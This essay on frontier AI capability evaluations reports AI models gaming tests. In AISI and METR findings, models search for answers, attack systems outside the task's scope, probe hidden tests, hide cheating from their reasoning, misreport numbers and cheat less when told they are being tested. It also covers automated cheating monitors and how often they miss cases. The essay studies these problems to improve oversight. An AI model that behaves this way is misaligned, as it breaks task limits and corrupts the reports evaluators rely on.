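A developer can inflate a score without exposing the model to any answers. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the LessWrong forum, points out that only 14 tasks were between one and four hours long, the range that mattered most for leading models' time horizons in 2025, and that their topics were public. A developer could train on those topics, perhaps without intending to influence the test. The model would become better at such tasks, but its time horizon would overstate how well it did on other work of the same length.

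Hints in the prompt are harder to classify, because every useful prompt gives the model some help. Greenblatt and colleagues propose that a model has a capability if it demonstrates that capability under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that doesn't effectively supply the capability. A reasonable prompt could tell the model to act as a professional French translator, but it couldn't include a French–English dictionary.

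That standard suits a test of what the model knows, but a score obtained with a dictionary that any user can buy still counts towards the prompted ceiling. A score doesn't count if the prompt identifies which line of a program contains the security flaw, since a real attacker wouldn't have that information. Hints like this can get into a prompt by accident when someone improves it after reading the test tasks. Oracle feedback is also a hint, and is fair only if users could check their answers too. Stating a task's objective usually leaks nothing, because the model still has to work out how to achieve it.

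An evaluator can measure how much the suspect sentence contributed to the score by removing it and running the test again. The evaluator should do this on fresh tasks, for the same reason that a prompt chosen as the best of many should be scored on a fresh test set.

### Cheating

A model can also get a high score by breaking the rules. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching the goal through an action that the rules forbid or that is outside the task's scope. Limits on what the model may do are especially important in a hacking exercise, because the model is supposed to attack one system and leave the others alone.

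All the models AISI examined tried to cheat on some of its hacking exercises. They searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that weren't the target, and probed the testing software for the answer. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Cheating didn't consistently rise or fall with capability, and AISI thinks training methods matter more. In one test, a mistake in the setup had made the task impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own infrastructure, which set off a security alert.

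Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. The models didn't consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't help either, because many cheated without mentioning it there. Some considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

AISI uses another language model to check each trajectory for cheating, and people read transcripts before it publishes a capability score. It knows of no successful cheating that has affected its published results. To estimate how many cases the automated monitor misses, AISI tested the monitor on known examples. If a monitor catches 80% of known cases and finds 100 in 1,000 runs, the true number would be about 125. If all 25 missed cases counted as successes, they would inflate the score by 2.5 percentage points. The real inflation could be larger,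 because the known examples are ones that somebody spotted, and others may be harder to detect.

Closing loopholes in the tasks reduces the need to detect cheating. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) removed 15 tasks from its suite and updated 53, in many cases because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was faulty or the task was easy to cheat on. Serious problems still occurred a few months later.

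### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected more cheating than it had with any other public model in the same simple harness. In one task, the model used code hidden in its trial submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR normally counts a run with cheating as a failure. This time it also calculated the result in two other ways:

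| Runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Dropped | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

An invented example shows how much a score can depend on how the evaluator counts cheating. Suppose a model makes 30 attempts at tasks that take people 16 hours. It succeeds honestly in 6, fails honestly in 12 and cheats in 12. Its success rate is 20% (6/30) if cheating counts as failure, 33% (6/18) if the evaluator drops those runs, and 60% (18/30) if cheating counts as success. The time-horizon formula from earlier, with a slope b of 0.7, converts these rates to horizons of about 4, 8 and 24 hours.

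METR didn't regard any of its three figures as a robust measurement. The lowest depends on how well METR detected cheating, since each missed case counts as a success. It may also be too low, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it properly. The highest counts cheating as success. Finding a hidden answer can take skill, but a different skill from the one the task was meant to measure. A horizon of 270 hours is also far beyond what the tasks can measure, since only 5 of the 228 take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

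Dropping the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. Dropping runs can also bias the estimate. If a model cheats mainly when it is stuck, the runs that remain will be the ones that were going well.

METR relied instead on the model's scores on other benchmarks, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. From these it concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks. It judged that the model couldn't fully automate AI research. That conclusion is plausible, but it rests partly on figures from OpenAI, which also had the right to review the report before publication. METR says the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

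Calculating the result in all three ways is a good habit even when cheating is rare, because the gap between the figures shows how much the cheating matters. If the gap is large, the evaluator can close the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks, as with any other spurious failure. Clearer rules may also help, since METR thinks the wording of the prompt and the task influences how often models cheat.

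### How later evaluations handle the problem

METR's more recent work depends less on a single time horizon. When METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, it concluded that the model was a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It based this mainly on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun contest described earlier and a questionnaire and interview with Anthropic's researchers. Cheating on a test task can't distort evidence from inside the company, but outsiders have to trust the people who supply that evidence.

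METR has also changed its tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warned that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers considered none of them useful. A task like this has no hidden answer file for a model to find, but human marking is slower and relies on the markers' judgement.

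Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a report that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If so, their scores should be easier to interpret. But METR had said in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol that it might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might only have become harder to catch.

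In a small experiment described in the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested two Anthropic models on a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The sentence reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, the cheating rate in an obvious test may understate the rate elsewhere, and evaluators should measure it both with and without such a sentence.

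The same post reports that Fable 5.2 cheated so rarely across a wider set of tasks that peralice at first assumed the cases flagged by the automated marker were false alarms. A closer look showed that the marker was right and that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code.

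## What should release decisions assume about untested prompting?

When a developer decides whether to release a model, no one can yet know its best prompt or harness. Large developers usually base the decision partly on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model could help someone cause serious harm. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies have published safety policies, and every policy in METR's original 2024 study used such thresholds.

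Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) spells out the usual reasoning. If an assessment finds that a model hasn't reached a threshold, the company deems its risk acceptable, because the model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute much to severe harm. In terms of scores, the argument runs as follows:

1. The model's measured score is below a threshold score, τ.
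2. Someone would need the model to perform at τ or above to cause the harm.
3. Therefore nobody can use the model to cause the harm.

Step 1 describes the setup that the developer tested, but step 3 covers every setup that a user might find. A properly run test gives only a lower bound on the prompted ceiling, and a lower bound below τ is compatible with a ceiling above it. The developer also needs to show that

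measured score + sampling error + elicitation gap < τ

where the gap is the one for the most capable user of concern, at that user's budget. A valid score above τ needs no such addition, because one successful setup is enough to show that the model can reach the threshold. Poor elicitation can therefore cause a developer to clear a dangerous model, but not to flag a harmless one.

### A pass at one budget and a failure at another

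Suppose a developer treats a model as dangerous if it can solve at least half of a large population of hacking tasks. The developer tests the model on 200 of them, and its score rises by 10 points with each tenfold increase in tokens.

| Token limit per task | Score | Upper end of one-sided 95% interval | Clearly below 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 38% | 44% | Yes |
| 10 million | 45% | 51% | No |
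| 50 million | 52% | 58% | No |

A developer who stopped at 2 million tokens would have cleared the model. Testing 2,000 tasks at that limit would have lowered the upper end of the confidence interval to 40% and made the wrong conclusion look more secure, because the interval reflects uncertainty from the choice of tasks but not from the choice of setup. AISI's running costs showed that a determined attacker could easily afford the larger token budget.

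The way an evaluator counts refusals can also decide the result. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes a test of hands-on biological knowledge with a threshold of 80%. An earlier model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, had scored 65% on it as marked and 83.8% when OpenAI counted refusals as correct. The second figure is sensible to compare with the threshold because it assumes the model could have answered every question it refused, but it doesn't account for correct answers the model may have missed because of a poor prompt.

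### What the rules and policies ask for

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a developer can demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission's enforcement powers start on August 2, 2026, and models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

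According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the code's appendix on elicitation requires "at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods" that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model. Examples include more test-time compute, better scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning and prompt engineering. The institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) adds that signatories must base their decisions to release a model on whether its systemic risks are acceptable.

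Google DeepMind seeks to apply scaffolding and inference compute suited to each threat scenario. It accepts that others may put much more effort into elicitation than it does when assessing risk, and concludes that its evaluations need to be conservative. It makes an exception for the ability to do AI research, because it doesn't expect anyone else to work much harder at eliciting that than it does. It can therefore also use its own rate of progress as evidence. This is a good way to address the elicitation gap, but it works only where the developer is among the most determined users.

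Anthropic's requirements have become less specific. Its 2023 policy called for using 1% of compute on elicitation. In 2024 it replaced this with a requirement to match the expected efforts of potential adversaries, because specific methods can become outdated. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from July, Anthropic promises "significant effort" to investigate the case for risk but doesn't state an amount, which makes the promise hard for outsiders to check. The numerical rule didn't guarantee good elicitation, though. Anthropic later found that some of its tests under the 2023 policy had left out basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting.

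OpenAI (2026) describes its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to severe risks. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* reports that the framework treats the result of any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on a model's capability. According to the same article, OpenAI plans to combine frequent tests that need few resources with less frequent but more rigorous ones.

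| Document | Operative words | Standard for the effort |
|---|---|---|
| EU code, as summarised by the Future of Life Institute | "at least state-of-the-art" | Best current practice, likely misusers and expected use |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" | The threat scenario |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | "significant effort" | No stated amount |
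| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 system card | "a variety of elicitation methods" | No stated amount |

The EU code seems the most demanding of these because it judges a developer's effort by standards outside the company. A developer that used last year's methods could fall short of the code even if those methods satisfied its own policy.

American rules are looser. Anthropic says that California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, but gives them flexibility in how they carry out safety measures. The federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted guidance, AI 800-1, on managing the misuse of powerful models. NIST guidance is voluntary, so developers don't have to make any particular effort. The research centre GovAI asked NIST to define more clearly which models the first draft covered and when following it mattered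 most.

### Setting a margin from past gains

A safety margin is the distance a developer requires between the measured score and the threshold. Policies have tended to describe margins in words. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed a release under existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. A framework document by METR (2025), based on the EU code, calls for "appropriate safety margins".

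A developer could use its past releases to estimate how much untested prompting might raise a model's score. Suppose it takes ten earlier models and compares its own score before each release with the best score anyone reached in the following year at the relevant budget. Suppose the gains were 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9, 12, 18 and 31 points.

A margin of 18 points would have covered nine of the ten models, but the risk that a new model exceeds it is more than 10%. If the new model's gain is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all eleven, it has a 2 in 11 chance, or 18%, of exceeding 18 points and a 1 in 11 chance, or 9%, of exceeding 31 points. To reduce the risk to 5% by this method, the developer would need records for at least 19 models and a margin as large as the largest gain among them.

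With a threshold of 50% and 200 test tasks, a model must score below about 27% to be cleared under an 18-point margin, and below about 15% under a 31-point margin. Either margin would have stopped the model in the earlier example, but so would a test at 50 million tokens. A margin is therefore best kept for what the developer can't test directly.

Past gains may also not predict the next one well. Published gains and gains over a weak setup tend to overestimate it, for the reasons given earlier. Gains from older models may underestimate it, because newer models often make better use of large token budgets. Gains vary widely between tasks, so the developer's records should come from tasks like those in the new test.

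Anthropic's 2023 policy expressed its margin as a sixfold buffer in training scale. Most techniques in the 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues had a compute-equivalent gain above 5, so missing a single technique in testing could have used up nearly all of that buffer. Anthropic dropped the figure in 2024, saying that evaluation science wasn't mature enough to predict precisely how large the buffer should be.

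Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its main ones to catch models that might cross a main threshold before the next assessment. The gap between the two therefore mainly allows for progress from one model to the next. It may be too small if it also has to cover gains from prompts not yet discovered for the current model.

### What a wide margin costs

A margin that is too wide makes developers restrict or delay models that are harmless. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, and admits that this can hinder legitimate users. It also argues that GPT-5.6 is better at finding and fixing security flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, so a delay would hold back defenders as well. If the margin is so wide that every new model fails, developers can no longer use the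 test to tell which models need the most care.

The right safety margin for untested prompting depends on what the developer will do when a model fails the evaluation. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would do 50 times as much harm as adding safeguards to a harmless one. If the safeguards work, they are worth adding whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 2%. If the only alternative is to cancel the release, and cancelling would do ten times as much harm as adding safeguards, the break-even chance is 20%. The same evidence can therefore justify adding safeguards but not cancelling the release, so a wide margin is easiest to defend when the response to a failure does little harm.

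OpenAI cautiously treated all three GPT-5.6 models as having "High" capability in biology and applied the matching safeguards, while noting that further laboratory studies might change the conclusion. The models beat the indicative thresholds on three of four tests for High capability, two of which OpenAI thought might no longer be informative. An elicitation gap at the High level matters much less under this approach, because the decision already assumes that the models have the capability. A gap still matters for OpenAI's claim that they fall below the next level, "Critical".

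### Why a result gets old

A model's prompted ceiling at a fixed number of tokens stays the same as long as its weights do, but people get closer to it as they find better prompts and harnesses, as they did with Naptime for GPT-4 Turbo. As prices fall, a user with a fixed budget can also buy more tokens, which raises that user's ceiling.

Suppose the user of concern can afford only 2 million tokens per task when the model in the earlier example comes out, so 38% is the right score to use. If the price of its tokens halves every six months, the score that the user can reach rises by about 3 points each time and gets to 50% after two years. If someone also publishes a harness that adds 4 points, it gets there after about 16 months.

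Old test results can also come to overstate how dangerous a model is, because software companies fix the flaws it could exploit and defenders get better tools. A new test may then show that the model is less dangerous than it was at its release, even though its score on the old tasks has gone up.

### When to test again

Developers can test again on a fixed schedule, when they change the model, or when something changes outside the company. The documents give different weight to each.

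Samwald and colleagues call for "lighter-touch" evaluations at trigger points, which developers may define by measures such as time, training compute, user access or inference compute. These evaluations don't have to meet the standards in the appendix on elicitation. They therefore take less work, but a quick test with an old harness is likely to miss a danger that appears only with a new one. Samwald and colleagues also say developers must monitor models after release and assess them more deeply if the evidence calls for it.

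Google DeepMind's main trigger for another full assessment is a new version of the model with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance. A better public harness for an unchanged model doesn't meet that condition, though the company's monitoring after release could still lead to further analysis. Anthropic's 2024 policy addressed this more directly by requiring a new assessment after six months of accumulated improvements in techniques applied after training. Under its current policy, Anthropic instead promises a risk report every three to six months covering all its publicly deployed models.

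Testing more often can make each test worse. Anthropic originally set an interval of three months between tests. It once missed the deadline by three days while its staff refined their elicitation, and then lengthened the interval to six months, partly to avoid rushed work.

A more precise trigger would track how much of the margin outside changes have used up. The developer could commit in advance to a full test once they have used half of it. Suppose a model cleared its threshold with 18 points to spare, and its score rises by 10 points per tenfold increase in tokens. If token prices fell fourfold, the same budget would buy four times as many tokens, which would use about 6 points of the margin. A new harness that adds 5 points on a small set of development tasks would bring the total to 11, so a full test would be due. Because the set of tasks is small, the developer could easily rerun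 it whenever a promising harness appears.

### Models that nobody can recall

Retesting helps most when the developer controls access to the model. If a hosted model fails a later test, the developer can tighten its safeguards, limit who may use it or withdraw it. Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can't take back downloaded copies. Google DeepMind warns that releasing weights may let people remove the safeguards. Anyone with the weights can also fine-tune the model to exceed the best performance prompting can achieve.

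The margin for an open-weight model therefore has to cover the whole period in which people might want to misuse the model. If token prices halve every six months, as in the earlier example, a hosted model that the developer tests twice a year needs about 3 points of margin to account for cheaper tokens. An open-weight model that remains useful to attackers for three years needs about 18 points, not counting any allowance for better harnesses or fine-tuning.

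Testing an open-weight model after its release still has some value for warning defenders and deciding about the next release. A cautious developer could first offer the model through its own interface, see how far outsiders raise its scores, and only then release the weights. Google DeepMind's policy doesn't rule out releasing the weights of a model that has reached a threshold, if the company judges that the benefits outweigh the risks.

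### What a system card reports

A system card is a developer's account of a model's safety tests at release. OpenAI's July 2026 card for GPT-5.6 plots results against reasoning effort instead of giving only one score per test. In ExploitGym, models try to turn 869 known software flaws into working attacks, and the card plots their success rate against output tokens under time limits of two and six hours. These plots let readers check whether a score was still rising at the largest budget.

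These curves show how performance changes with the amount of thinking while most of the setup stays fixed, so a flat curve doesn't rule out a large gain from another harness. OpenAI acknowledges this and lists additional prompting, fine-tuning, longer runs and different scaffolding as ways to get better performance from the models than its tests did.

The card relies most heavily on a negative result when it claims that GPT-5.6 Sol is below Critical in cybersecurity. To reach that level, a model would have to do something like develop working attacks on many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI gave Sol the source code of widely used software and a harness that could pursue many lines of investigation for days. Sol found credible flaws and partly exploited some, but produced no complete working attack. OpenAI attributes the failure to poor judgement about which leads to investigate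 in depth, not to too narrow a search.

This is much better evidence than a low score on a short test, because the budget was large and OpenAI examined why the model failed. But the reasons for the failure also suggest where better elicitation might help. A harness that ranked leads well could supply some of the missing judgement, and the system would still count as working without human help.

According to the card, OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around the safeguards on many requests. The card's chapter on capabilities gives no comparable total for the search for better prompts and harnesses, so readers can't judge how much harder an outsider might try.

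When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it determined that the model hadn't crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, so that the case for safety didn't rest only on the claim that the model lacked the capability.

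### What outside evaluators still lack

Several outside groups tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, with varying access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risk, received two pre-release versions and a variant without the usual guardrails, and OpenAI turned off the biological content filters. These changes largely rule out refusals as a cause of low scores. UK AISI could read Sol's full reasoning but not the older models' reasoning, which made some comparisons unreliable.

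AISI's results show that a little more elicitation could matter a lot. Sol completed a simulated attack on one company network in 7 of 10 attempts. It never completed the attack on a second, better-defended network, but it reached step 21 of 23 in 3 of 10 attempts. A slightly better harness might be enough to finish the attack, or the last two steps might be far harder than the rest. AISI cautions that both networks are smaller and simpler than those of real companies.

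*General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki, describes two exemptions from the EU code's requirement for independent external evaluations. A developer can skip the evaluations if it can't find a qualified evaluator, or if its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply. The second exemption relies partly on similar benchmark scores. Two models with the same score under a common harness can have very different elicitation gaps, so a developer should compare the models under the best setup for each before claiming this exemption.

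Company policies leave more to the company's discretion. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a risk report in only two cases. The first is when the report covers models that cross the policy's threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits important information. The second is when the trust that helps oversee the company requests a review. Reviewers see an almost complete report and have about 30 days to comment. They can check the reasoning, but they would also need to run the model to look for a better prompt.

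Leading companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, according to Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). To narrow the elicitation gap, evaluators would need a version of the model that doesn't refuse, its full reasoning, a large token budget and enough time to build their own harness. The developer's record of failed setups would also help, because evaluators could then spend their time on untried approaches.
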